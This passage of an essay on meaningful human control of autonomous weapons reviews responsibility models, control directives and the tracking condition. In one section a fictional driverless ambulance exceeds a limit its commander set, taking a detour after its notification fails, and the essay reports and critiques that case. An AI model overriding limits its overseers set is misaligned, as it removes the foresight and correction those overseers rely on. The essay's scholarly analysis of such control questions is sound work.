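- Hardware. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away.
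- Time and place. The commander can choose an area and an hour at which civilians are unlikely to be present, and have the weapon deactivate itself afterwards.
- Target parameters. The commander can require a higher level of confidence, demand that several sensors agree, or load a list of markings that the weapon must not attack.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A commander who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 can therefore keep the weapon away from building sites, or send it at night when farmers are asleep and enemy tanks are still in the field. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood thinks the commander still controlled the weapon, though not completely the outcome. He thinks the same is true of a soldier who throws a grenade into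 a building from which enemies are shooting, knowing that a civilian might be inside.

Wood calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what a person has already decided, much as a thermostat keeps a room at the temperature its owner chose. A "will-offloading" system makes the decision for the person. His main example is decision-support software, which can take over the decision even when a human approves every strike. The human sees the software's recommendation first, which shapes their thinking, and people who trust the software more than themselves stop using their own judgment. Someone who launches an off-the-loop weapon, which nobody can stop afterward, has to consider the targets, the bystanders and the weapon's weaknesses beforehand. Wood concludes that such a weapon may be under better control than one that needs human approval to strike.

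This is a real insight, but the type of system does not guarantee that a person made the judgement, which is what matters. Wood admits that good design and training can stop decision-support software from being will-offloading. Conversely, a commander who accepts the default search area and confidence level that planning software suggests has offloaded the decision before the weapon takes off.

Wood's account of control also contains a tension. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air controls his gun, though he uses it with gross negligence. Elsewhere he says that a machine is under meaningful human control if its user can reasonably foresee the outcomes and knows how to narrow them. The first standard is so easy to meet that we would learn almost nothing about a weapon by applying it, while the more demanding second standard makes control depend on time, because outcomes are harder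 to foresee the further ahead they are. Wood accepts some of this. He calls for more extensive precautions as distances in time and space grow, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. But he maintains that distance never undermines control by itself.

### Longer runs, wider areas and faster scenes

Whether precautions remain adequate depends on how long the weapon runs, how wide an area it searches and how fast the scene changes. Suppose square D-14 contains no bulldozers when the weapon starts, and they arrive at random, on average one every hundred hours. The chance that at least one arrives during the search is about 1 percent if the search lasts an hour, 21 percent if it lasts a day and 81 percent if it lasts a week. If the weapon searches ten such squares for a day, the chance is 91 percent.

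These numbers are invented, but the formula behind them is useful. If civilians arrive at a rate of *r* per square per hour, the chance that at least one arrives in *A* squares over *T* hours is 1 − e^(−*rAT*). Because the three quantities are multiplied, a commander can offset a longer run by searching a smaller area, or a busier place by allowing less time. This supports Wood, since a commander who knows roughly how often civilians appear can control the risk by limiting time and area, without anyone having to watch.

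The limits a commander sets for a quiet area may no longer suit it if the rate at which civilians enter the area changes. For example, a ceasefire might send farmers back to their fields, or refugees might come through on tractors. More sensors may help the weapon distinguish a tractor from a tank, but they won't help if the tank's crew has surrendered or the battle that made the tank worth destroying has ended, because the tank is still the kind of object the commander told the weapon to attack.

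Wood could reply that all weapons share this problem, since circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. That's true, but a ceasefire is far more likely to begin during a weapon's week-long patrol than during the second or so that a bullet is in flight. At some point the commander can no longer reasonably foresee what the weapon will do, and so has lost control by Wood's own standard. Wood and O'Connell therefore disagree less than they seem to about long deployments in changeable places. They do disagree about short deployments in stable places, where Wood has the better argument.

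Part of the remaining dispute is about the word "attack". Wood notes that an attack in international law can be a concerted effort larger than a single strike. If the whole operation in D-14 is one attack, a commander who launches the weapon after checking the square decides at the time of attack, as Human Rights Watch demands. If the strike on each vehicle is a separate attack, the same commander decides too early for all of them. The events on the ground are the same under both descriptions, so it seems better to ask how old the commander's information is when each vehicle is hit.

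### Advance control directives

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes a procedure for making decisions in advance, with three situations in mind where people cannot usefully supervise a machine as it works. Some systems are too fast, such as software that responds to a cyberattack. Others are so slow that attention wanders, such as an underwater drone that crosses an ocean at a few knots. Sometimes there are too many machines to supervise at once, as in a swarm.

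Her model is the advance care directive, a document in which patients state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves. An advance control directive would do the same for an autonomous system. Before a mission, the commander simulates possible situations with lawyers, engineers and other experts. They slow down fast systems and speed up slow ones so that a human can follow each decision. The commander then signs a document that describes the system and its weaknesses, the conditions in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. The system keeps records for later review.

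Devitt's proposed directive preserves much of what Asaro asks for, including time to deliberate, expert information and a named person who answers for the result. Devitt also takes from medicine the idea that consent counts only if it is informed, so commanders who sign on the basis of partial or misleading information would not be fully responsible for what follows. She argues that any justified autonomous weapon should have a directive, but not that any particular weapon is justified.

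A directive removes the chance to reconsider. Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to affect the outcomes that matter, despite some successes, for example with dementia patients. Patients' conditions change quickly, and the planning conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can be limited to a few functions that people can plan for, and that a machine will not change its mind about the agreement. But the comparison with medicine is less favourable than this suggests, because relatives or doctors read a care directive at the bedside, where they can see if it no longer fits. Nobody is in a position to make that check for an off-the-loop weapon, so its directive has to be better than a medical one.

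### Command instead of control

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, want to drop the word "control". They think it implies constant supervision by a person who can step in at any moment, which is slow and relies on radio links that an enemy can jam. They prefer to start from mission command, a philosophy that many Western militaries profess. The commander explains a mission's purpose, the result to achieve and the risks to accept, and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. Devitt's directive lists bounded actions for a range of scenarios, whereas Hepworth and colleagues would delegate authority to the machine to act within the commander's intent.

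Their fictional example is a driverless vehicle that takes an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers three routes, and the commander picks a partly concealed one. Its orders are to put concealment before speed, and to send a notification with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle sends a message, detects that the message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway because the commander's overall intent is to save the soldier without being seen. The commander approves the detour after it has begun, and the soldier reaches surgery.

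Hepworth and colleagues treat this as the system working as it should, and for an ambulance it probably is. Their proposal keeps the human's intent, authority and accountability but gives up direct intervention. However, the vehicle also exceeded a limit its commander had set. Wood's argument depends on limits that hold, and a weapon that could relax its own limits whenever the radio failed would undermine the foresight his kind of control requires. If such a weapon left its assigned square to pursue the commander's broader purpose, later approval could not reverse any deaths it caused outside it.

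Mission command among humans also relies on the threat of punishment, which can't deter a machine. A general can delegate partly because a lieutenant who stretches an order knows that a court martial may follow. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust doesn't carry over to machines, and they place accountability in the team and the existing military structure. That may be enough for transport. For a weapon, meaningful human command is safest when the machine can choose its own route but not what, where or when to attack. With that restriction, it is close to Wood's position.

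### When distance in time weakens control

A delay before impact weakens human control when the facts that justified the attack may change and nobody able to stop it would notice. The crew of a cruise missile that flies for two hours toward an isolated ammunition bunker retains considerable control, because the target will almost certainly not change in that time. A drone that searches a town for armed men may be beyond human control after ten minutes. An abort link can compensate for a long flight only if someone is watching the target and has time to act.

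A decision made just before an attack gives a person little control if they have no time to think or see only what the software displays. During a mass attack, the operator of a coastal battery might have eight seconds to decide on each missile. A commander may exercise more control by confirming with air traffic control that the sector is empty, closing it to airliners and switching on automatic mode for ten minutes. If the commander leaves automatic mode on over the weekend, after the airspace has reopened, the same settings no longer amount to control. Permission to fire should therefore expire when the information it was based on is no longer current, and someone should have to check the situation again before renewing it.

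## How much a human must contribute to the outcome

A person can decide at the right moment, with current information, and still have no effect on what happens. If a coastal battery would have fired at the same track whichever button the operator pressed, the operator's approval made no difference to the attack. Control seems to require making a difference. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) starts from the premise that nobody meaningfully controls a system without some causal responsibility for what it does.

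The usual way to test whether someone made a difference is to ask what would have happened if they had acted otherwise. If a missile would have stayed on its launcher if its operator had refused to approve the launch, the approval contributed to the attack. But this test shows only whether someone made a difference, not how much, and nearly everyone connected with the missile battery passes it. The missile might also have stayed on its launcher if the developer had written the identification software differently or the commander had closed the sector. To say how much difference is enough for control, we need a way to measure it.

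Douer and Meyer, engineers at Tel Aviv University, also separate two meanings of "responsible". Role responsibility covers the duties for which a person answers to others, while causal responsibility is the person's effect on the outcome. An operator who must approve every launch has a lot of role responsibility but may have very little causal responsibility.

### Measuring the operator's share

The Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, treats a person and a machine as one system that gathers information, analyses it, selects an action and carries it out. It has the following variables:

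- The surroundings are in one of *N* possible states, such as "target" or "not a target". Each state has *m* measurable features, *E*₁ to *E*ₘ, such as an object's speed or heat. Different states can produce the same readings, so some doubt always remains.
- *Y*₁ to *Y*ₘ are the machine's measurements of these features, and *X*₁ to *X*ₘ are the human's. Either may be unable to observe some of them.
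- *Y*ₐ and *X*ₐ are the probabilities that the machine and the human assign to each state.
- *Y*ₛ and *X*ₛ are the actions that the machine and the human select.
- *Z* is the action that the whole system carries out.

The model measures how much of *Z* the machine's variables leave open. For this it uses entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. If *X* can take several values, each with probability *p*(*x*), its entropy is

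H(*X*) = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 98% of the time has only 0.14 bits, because guessing heads is nearly always right. A two-headed coin has 0 bits. Conditional entropy, H(*X* | *Y*), is the average uncertainty that remains about *X* for someone who knows *Y*.

The human's share of responsibility for the system's output is then

Resp(*Z*) = H(*Z* | *Y*₁ … *Y*ₘ, *Y*ₐ, *Y*ₛ) / H(*Z*)

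The numerator is the uncertainty about the final action that remains once everything the machine measured, calculated and selected is known. In the model, all of this uncertainty comes from the human because the system has no other internal source of randomness. The ratio is 0 if the machine's variables fully determine the action and 1 if they give no information about it.

Douer and Meyer apply the model to a weapon that detects and classifies objects by itself, while a human decides whether each attack goes ahead. This leaves one machine variable, *Y*, which is the label "target" or "noise", and one human variable, *X*, which is the decision to engage or abort. Since the human has the last word, *Z* is the same as *X*, and the formula becomes

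Resp(*Z*) = H(*X* | *Y*) / H(*X*) = [H(*X*, *Y*) − H(*Y*)] / H(*X*)

where H(*X*, *Y*) is the entropy of the label and the decision taken together.

Suppose the battery's software flags half of all tracks as hostile, and the operator fires on 98% of the flagged tracks and 2% of the others. The operator then fires on half of all tracks, so H(*X*) is 1 bit. Someone who knows whether the software flagged a track can predict the operator's decision 98% of the time, which leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so the human share is 0.14. The second form of the formula gives the same answer. The four combinations of label and decision have probabilities of 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.49, so their joint entropy is 1.14 bits, and subtracting 1 bit for the label leaves 0.14.

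If the operator fires on 70% of the flagged tracks and 30% of the others, the share rises to about 0.88. The scale is far from linear, so the share can be this high even though the operator agrees with the software seven times out of ten.

Some operators get strange scores. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 1, the maximum. One who always does the opposite of what the software recommends scores 0, because the label predicts every decision, even though this operator has reversed every outcome. One who fires at everything has no score, because the formula divides zero by zero.

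### What the model assumes and predicts

Douer and Meyer exclude such operators from their weapon example by assuming the human is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is. They also assume that the human and the machine observe different, uncorrelated properties of each object, such as its appearance and its radar signature. The readings follow bell curves of equal width for targets and non-targets. In the example, the designer and the operator start with the same view of how bad each kind of mistake is, and the operator's view doesn't depend on the label.

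Finally, the whole system has to be stationary and ergodic, which means roughly that its probabilities don't change over time and can be estimated from one long record. These conditions rarely hold in war, since enemies change their tactics and operators learn and get tired. The model also doesn't account for how long decisions take.

Assuming that the operator has independent information can overstate the human's contribution. At many consoles, the operator sees only what the software has derived from the same radar. An operator with no other source cannot improve on the software's label, so a rational one would follow it and score 0.

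Douer and Meyer's main prediction, which they prove under their assumptions, is that the human share falls as the machine's detection sensitivity rises and grows as the human's sensitivity rises. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average readings for targets and non-targets, in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a d′ of 1 classifies 69% of objects correctly, and one with a d′ of 2.3 classifies 87% correctly. In Douer and Meyer's example, where one object in five is a target, the share is below 20% once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human and close to zero once it is more than three times as sensitive. When the two are equally sensitive, the share is 60–80% if both are poor and 40–60% if both are accurate, because the human has more reason to rely on an accurate machine.

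The model also gives the same score to a human in the loop, who must approve an attack, and a human on the loop, who can veto it. Approving and declining to veto carry the same information when time doesn't matter, but it often does. If an operator has eight seconds to decide and freezes, an in-the-loop weapon won't fire, but an on-the-loop weapon will.

Douer and Meyer conclude that demanding a human in the loop "can be misleading and futile". They argue that as machines improve, states will have to remove the human or limit the automation, unless they keep people at consoles just to satisfy a regulation. This dilemma is real when the human does the same job as the machine but sees less well, though it is less pressing, as they point out, when the human knows something the machine doesn't. For example, a telephone line to air traffic control would help the battery's operator more than another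 hour studying the radar picture.

### Theoretical, measured and felt responsibility

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality-control workers in a factory. On each trial they saw a rectangle and decided whether to accept it as intact or reject it as defective. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green square showed an automatic classifier's verdict. Students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

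Half of the students saw lengths that overlapped so much that their own d′ was 1, and the other half had a d′ of 2.3. Each student used both a poor classifier (d′ of 1) and a good one (d′ of 2.3), completing 100 trials with each. The first 50 trials with each classifier were mainly practice.

A second experiment gave two good classifiers to 30 students whose own d′ was 1. The classifiers differed only in their thresholds. One threshold suited the students' payoffs, while the other made the classifier flag items so readily that it caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones.

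For each condition, Douer and Meyer calculated the responsibility a perfectly rational worker would have (theoretical responsibility) and applied the same formula to what the students did (measured responsibility). They also asked the students how much they had relied on the classifier and converted the answers into a score for felt responsibility from 1 to 7.

| Student's d′ | Classifier | Theoretical | Measured | Felt (1–7) |
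|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poor | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| 1 | Good | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| 2.3 | Poor | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| 2.3 | Good | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good, suitable threshold | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| 1 (second experiment) | Good, overcautious threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

Across these six conditions, the theoretical and measured averages have a correlation of 0.98. The model predicts very well which arrangements leave people with a larger share, but is less accurate about the size of that share. It predicted that students with poor eyesight for the task and a good classifier would contribute 12%, but they contributed almost four times as much. The second experiment found nearly the same gap in a new group.

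Douer and Meyer attribute the gap to the students' overconfidence in their own judgement. The students' combined d′ was 2.0, below the classifier's 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the coloured square. Part of the excess could also be inconsistency, because the formula counts careless clicks as human contributions along with considered ones.

The second experiment is even stronger evidence that a large share is not good in itself. Changing the threshold raised the students' measured share from 43% to 85%, while their combined d′ fell from 2.0 to 1.0. They contributed more and made worse decisions because the classifier had become less useful to them. If a law required operators to contribute at least half of each decision, a manufacturer could comply by making its software worse.

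The students' sense of responsibility followed the same pattern as their measured responsibility. But a further analysis suggested that it depended mostly on how good they thought the classifier was, and less on what they had contributed. A weapons operator who wrongly believes the software is excellent may therefore feel little responsibility and stop trying when a correction is needed.

The participants were mostly engineering students, who had up to 30 seconds to look at one rectangle and learned immediately whether each answer was right. Operators in combat often have less time and may never learn what they hit. They also may not err in the same direction as the participants, since people can also show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny.

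### A tank of milk

Inquiries after an accident tend to focus on the person who pressed the button, even if that person had little influence over such decisions in general. *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) examines this problem in an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that one of the factory's 30 milk tanks is empty, the control-room operator presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. The sensors are right 99.975% of the time, and climbing up to check a tank means losing 15 minutes of production. An operator who wants to minimize losses should therefore always obey the alarm, even when it seems wrong, so the operator's ResQu score is zero.

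The researchers then described a case to five employees. An alarm indicates that a tank is empty, although the shift supervisor filled it half an hour earlier. While the supervisor is out of the room, the operator obeys the alarm at once and ruins about 2,000 litres of milk, a loss of 10,000 shekels. A control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The other four employees, who were the supervisor, the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker, all rated the operator's responsibility at or near the maximum.

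Douer and colleagues see something like the fundamental attribution error here, the tendency to blame a person's behaviour on the person instead of the situation. They call the answers anecdotal, which is fair with five respondents. But the supervisor also had a good argument that the operator could have called and asked. The calculation considered only two choices, flushing the tank or climbing up to look, and a phone call would have taken almost no effort. The score of zero therefore depends on which options the analyst included.

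Other people seem to share the managers' instinct. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged a case in which an AI told a person to make money and the person chose to do it by hacking banks. On average, they rated the person's causal role at 92 and the AI's at 25. The person in this case chose the method, unlike an operator who follows a recommendation, but the result fits the idea that people look first for a human who deliberately carried out the act.

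### Judging a single decision

The ResQu score is an average over many decisions, so it can't show who caused a particular disaster. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), Douer and Meyer add two measures for single events in which the human had the final say.

One measure is how much of the information behind the decision came from the human. It compares the best estimate from all the evidence with two others, one based only on the machine's report and one based only on the human's own observation. The closer the combined estimate is to the human's, the larger the human share. The other measure is how reasonable the action was. It divides e^*U* for the chosen action by e^*U* for the best available one, where *U* is the expected payoff given what the person knew.

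In Douer and Meyer's example, a machine reports a signal. Its report alone would make a signal 72% likely, while the person's own observation alone would make one 1% likely. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so the person rejects the report, but the machine was right. Douer and Meyer calculate that the person supplied 79% of the information and that the decision was entirely reasonable, despite the bad result.

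This improves on the average score because it separates bad decisions from bad luck. But it uses the decision-maker's own payoffs, so an operator who cares little about airline passengers could score as perfectly reasonable for taking a shot that most people would call reckless.

### Several people who could have stopped the missile

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern correct a flaw in the simple test that a person caused an outcome only if it wouldn't have happened without them. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The simple test wrongly implies that Suzy didn't break the bottle, because it would have broken without her throw.

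Roughly speaking, they count an action as a cause if the outcome would depend on it after some change to the other facts. The action's degree of responsibility is

1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of changes needed before the outcome depends on the action. An action that is not a cause at all scores 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, no single vote matters until five other voters change sides and make it 6–5, so *k* is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the vote was 6–5, each of the six majority voters could have changed the result alone, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. The five on the losing side score 0. The scores in the close election add up to six, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

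Now suppose four people at the coastal battery each have a button that stops an engagement: the operator, the commander, a safety officer and a liaison officer from air traffic control. None presses it, and the missile hits an airliner. Each scores 1, because any one of them could have prevented this alone. If the procedure requires two objections to stop a launch, each scores 1/2, because one other person would also have had to object. If any one of the four can order a launch and all four do, each scores 1/4, because the other three would also have had to withhold their orders to prevent it.

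Procedures can therefore give more people a veto without diluting anyone's responsibility, so long as one veto is enough to stop an attack. Requiring several people to object does dilute responsibility, as does letting several people authorize the same attack independently. The measure supports the common moral intuition that someone who could have stopped an attack alone isn't excused because others could have done so too.

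The scores depend on how the analyst describes the situation. Suppose the operator approves a launch, but automatic mode would have fired at the same track a few seconds later. If the analyst has to suppose that automatic mode was off before the approval matters, the operator scores 1/2. If the analyst may suppose that automatic mode was on but failed to fire, the operator scores 1. Chockler and Halpern face the same choice with Suzy, who scores 1 unless it is too unreasonable to suppose that Billy, a perfect shot, would have missed.

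Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, regards this dependence as an advantage because it moves the argument to which model best represents the world. That is a fair defence in a courtroom, where both sides can present their models, but it is less helpful to an engineer who needs a number before the weapon is built. Douer and Meyer similarly object that the measure applies to a known set of actions with a known result, whereas a designer has to consider many possible future events.

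### Why contribution is not yet control

Chockler and Halpern leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of their measure of responsibility, though they say that moral judgements need both. What the person knew affects only a separate "degree of blame", which averages the responsibility scores over the situations the person thought possible beforehand. At the battery, the liaison officer and the safety officer both score 1 for responsibility, even if the liaison officer had the airliner's flight plan and the safety officer's screen was frozen.

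*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) fills part of this gap by comparing an action with a particular alternative and accounting for what each party could know. But someone still has to decide which alternatives were realistic. In Trabucco's drone case, if a refusal would have held the drone back, the operator's silence has a degree of responsibility of 1, even though the operator had only fifteen seconds to think.

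The ResQu score has a different limitation. It counts every decision equally, regardless of what is at stake. The payoffs in the model affect how a rational operator decides, but not how much each decision counts toward the score. Suppose the software again flags half of all tracks, and the operator never fires on an unflagged track and refuses one flagged track in a thousand. The operator's share is then about 0.006, even if the refused track is always an airliner and the refusals matter more than anything else that happens at the battery.

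The score also leaves out people who decide earlier, such as the commander who closes a sector to airliners or sets how confident the software must be. These settings stay fixed while the battery runs, so they add nothing to the uncertainty being measured, and the formula attributes their effects to the machine. An analyst could add the commander's choices as another human variable and compare many weeks with different settings. Without that, a low score for the operator does not show that nobody controls the weapon. Wood's commander could make a large difference by setting limits in advance, even if the operator scores zero or there is no operator.

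Somebody's decisions therefore plausibly have to make a difference to what a weapon attacks, but there is no good reason to require a minimum contribution from the person at the console. Even a large contribution would not be enough, as the example of the coin-tosser shows. The law recognizes this to some extent. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that some forms of civil liability require only fairly simple causal control, while criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

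Two operators can both score 0.14 for causal contribution and have very different results. Suppose each handles 10,000 tracks, of which the software flags half for attack, and each overrules the software 2% of the time. The software is wrong about 100 of the tracks it flags and 100 of those it doesn't. The first operator, who has a good camera and a line to air traffic control, overrules the software in exactly these 200 cases and makes no mistakes. The second is bored and overrules it at random. On average, this operator attacks 98 of the 100 wrongly flagged tracks and 98 harmless tracks that the software didn't flag, for a total of 196 attacks on tracks that should have been left alone. The second operator's decisions to overrule the software have no connection to the reasons for doing so.

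## Whether the system responds to the right human reasons

An operator who overrules the software only when it is wrong is responding to reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this responsiveness the first of their two conditions for meaningful human control. They took the idea from a theory about people and extended it to machines, and most disputes about the condition arise from that extension.

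### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out the theory in a 1998 book. In their view, people are morally responsible for an action only if they have guidance control over it. This requires that the mechanism behind the action, meaning the process that led the person to act, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

Suppose a woman with severe agoraphobia sees someone collapse in the street outside her house. She could help without serious risk and knows that she ought to, but the phobia keeps her indoors. Although nobody is forcing her and the cause is in her own mind, the phobia would keep her inside even if the reasons for going out were much stronger, so she lacks guidance control and does not deserve blame. Her neighbour sees the same thing but stays in to watch the end of a film. He would have gone out if the person had been his son, so his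 way of deciding does respond to reasons, and he is to blame for ignoring a good one.

Fischer and Ravizza use imagined alternatives like this only to test how the mechanism actually works, so the neighbour does not need the power to make the person in the street his son.

The requirement of ownership excuses people who act because of brainwashing or manipulation. To own the mechanism behind their decisions, people must see that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for those effects. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin meets this requirement and cannot blame the coin. An operator who decides every launch this way, and so earns the maximum ResQu score, is to blame for using a coin but has no control over which aircraft the battery hits, because the coin doesn't respond to reasons.

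### Why the theory makes room for causes

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose this theory partly because it is compatibilist, meaning that it allows people to be responsible for actions that have ordinary causes, such as genes, upbringing and circumstances. Libertarians about free will think that responsibility requires a special power to act independently of such causes. Machines presumably lack this power, so on this view responsibility seems to disappear whenever a person hands a decision to a machine. Free will sceptics think that humans lack it too and that nobody is ever responsible for anything, in which case no way of controlling a weapon could make anyone responsible for it.

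Early compatibilists such as Hobbes and Hume thought that people were responsible if their actions came from their own desires instead of outside force. This condition is too easy to satisfy, because people with serious mental disorders also act on their desires. Modern compatibilists therefore require a capacity for rational control.

The case against libertarianism is not decisive, because a libertarian could say that a commander who freely switches on a weapon is responsible for what it does next. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not try to settle the general debate, but their choice of theory makes practical sense. A weapon system is a chain of causes from the radar to the fuze, so engineers need a theory for identifying which chains preserve responsibility.

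### From a person's mind to a weapon system

Fischer and Ravizza were thinking mainly of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon, its operators and their screens as part of the mechanism through which people act. They borrow from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge to define what it means for this combined system to respond to reasons.

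Nozick wanted to explain why a belief can be true and well supported without being knowledge. In one example, a viewer steps away from a live Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster fills the gap with last year's final, in which Federer also beat Nadal. The viewer comes back, sees Federer serving for the match, and switches off, believing he is this year's champion. Play resumes and Federer does win. The viewer was right, but would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost.

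Nozick therefore requires beliefs to track the truth. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven restate his requirement for a military system that reports whether something, *P*, is the case:

- If *P* were false, the system would not report *P*.
- If *P* were true, the system would report *P*.

*P* might be that there are children at the target. Both conditions concern what would happen in other circumstances, so a run of correct reports is not enough to satisfy them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted its pictures correctly only because most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background and the husky photographs did not, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

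The tracking condition requires a system under meaningful human control to respond, "demonstrably and verifiably", to both the relevant features of its surroundings and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. If either were different in a way that mattered, the system would behave differently. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept software that works with probabilities, and they expect people to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose.

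The people whose reasons matter can be designers, programmers or legislators as well as operators. The machine doesn't have to be sophisticated, because people can arrange its surroundings so that hard cases don't arise. For example, a city could provide separate lanes for driverless cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. Similarly, a commander could close a sector to airliners before switching on automatic mode.

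### A commander's reason to spare an airliner

Suppose the commander of the coastal battery wants to destroy bombers and cruise missiles but spare civilian aircraft. The battery as a whole should clearly respond to this reason, but it is less clear what that requires of each part.

The identification software must label an object differently when the object is an airliner, but it does not need to understand why airliners matter. If it learned from recordings in which every airliner had a working transponder, the radio device that broadcasts an aircraft's identity, it may respond to the transponder instead of the aircraft, as the classifier responded to snow. If 10 in 10,000 airliners have a failed transponder, the software could label all 10 hostile and still label 99.9% of airliners correctly. To discover this reliance on the transponder, testers would have to switch it off and leave everything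 else the same.

The software must also respond when the commander's reasons change. Suppose a relief flight is due at noon in an old type of transport plane that the enemy also flies. On radar it looks the same as the planes the commander wanted to shoot down yesterday. The software can respond to the new reason only if someone can enter it, perhaps as a flight plan or a temporary change to the threat library. If the developer has to retrain the software to change how it labels the plane, and retraining takes a month, the software does not track the commander's reasons in any useful sense.

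The missile's seeker is a harder case. In the last few seconds of flight, it steers toward a radar echo or a heat source, and a simple seeker has no representation of "civilian". If an airliner passes close to the bomber, the seeker may switch to the larger echo. Designers could prevent this by making the missile destroy itself when the seeker loses its first target, or someone could watch the engagement and use the abort link. Without either safeguard, the seeker would behave the same whether the commander wanted to spare airliners or hit them. Wood's anti-tank weapon, which can't tell a tank from a bulldozer, has a similar limitation.

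### What people want and what they have reason to do

The commander in this example wants what a commander ought to want, but Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, points out that the tracking condition is ambiguous when what people want differs from what they have good reason to want. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, usually understood as a belief combined with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. In his example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and doesn't want to get wet. If it is not going to rain, she has a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

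Suppose faulty intelligence convinces the battery's commander that an airliner is a bomber. If the battery tracks motivating reasons, it should help the commander fire. If it tracks normative reasons, it should hinder the commander, for example by displaying a warning or blocking the launch.

Veluwenkamp finds that researchers who apply the tracking condition usually write about intentions and plans, which are motivating rather than normative reasons. He argues that this is a mistake, because theories like Fischer and Ravizza's get their plausibility from cases such as addiction. An addict responds to her motivating reasons, since she wants the drug and takes it, but she lacks control because she can't respond to her normative reasons to stop.

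This argument is convincing, but it is hard to reconcile with one of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's own examples. They imagine a commander who knows that an autonomous weapon cannot comply with the law and deliberately uses it in an unlawful attack. They say that the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If the condition concerns normative reasons, the weapon seems to fail it, even though the commander is plainly responsible.

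Distinguishing between having a capacity and using it can solve this problem. Like the neighbour who watched his film, this commander was able to respond to good reasons and chose not to. The condition should therefore require that the commander and the weapon together could have responded to normative reasons. They could have, because the commander could have left the weapon switched off.

However, the capacity has to be more reliable in a weapon than in a person. As Veluwenkamp summarises Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a mechanism must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances but need only act on them in some. That is enough to justify blaming the neighbour, but a battery that spared airliners only in some circumstances would be unacceptable.

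Veluwenkamp also asks whose reasons a system should track. Some supporters of the condition use it to identify who is responsible, so that if a car responds to its driver's intentions, the driver is responsible for what it does. This works for motivating reasons, because they are mental states and each belongs to someone. But on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If the presence of 200 passengers is a reason for the commander to hold fire, it is also a reason for the operator, the library officer and the developer, so the battery's response to it does not show which of them was in control.

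Veluwenkamp sees three ways to deal with this. Supporters of tracking could deny that everyone shares the same normative reasons, but they would then have to reject many widely held moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but they would lose the support of the theories of responsibility that made tracking attractive. Veluwenkamp prefers the third option, which is to stop using tracking to identify who is responsible. Tracking would then require only that a system respond to the relevant normative reasons and facts. The tracing condition, which concerns people's understanding of the system and their own role, would identify the responsible people. This repair suits weapons well, because the passengers' lives are a reason to hold fire no matter which officer thinks of them.

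### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises two problems for this repair. One is that a system should sometimes do what its user wants despite good reasons against it. If a gambling addict tells a driverless car to take him to a casino, where he plans to gamble away his child's college fund, it is not obvious that the car should refuse. This problem matters less for weapons, because a commander has no claim to shoot down an airliner in the way that a gambler has some claim to run his own life, even badly.

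The other problem is that normative reasons often do not favour one option over the rest. Kozlovski gives the example of an officer who faces a mutiny over grievances such as unpaid wages. The officer could negotiate or punish. Considerations such as justice, speed, deterrence and reconciliation favour different responses, but no response is best overall, and more information or computing power would not change that.

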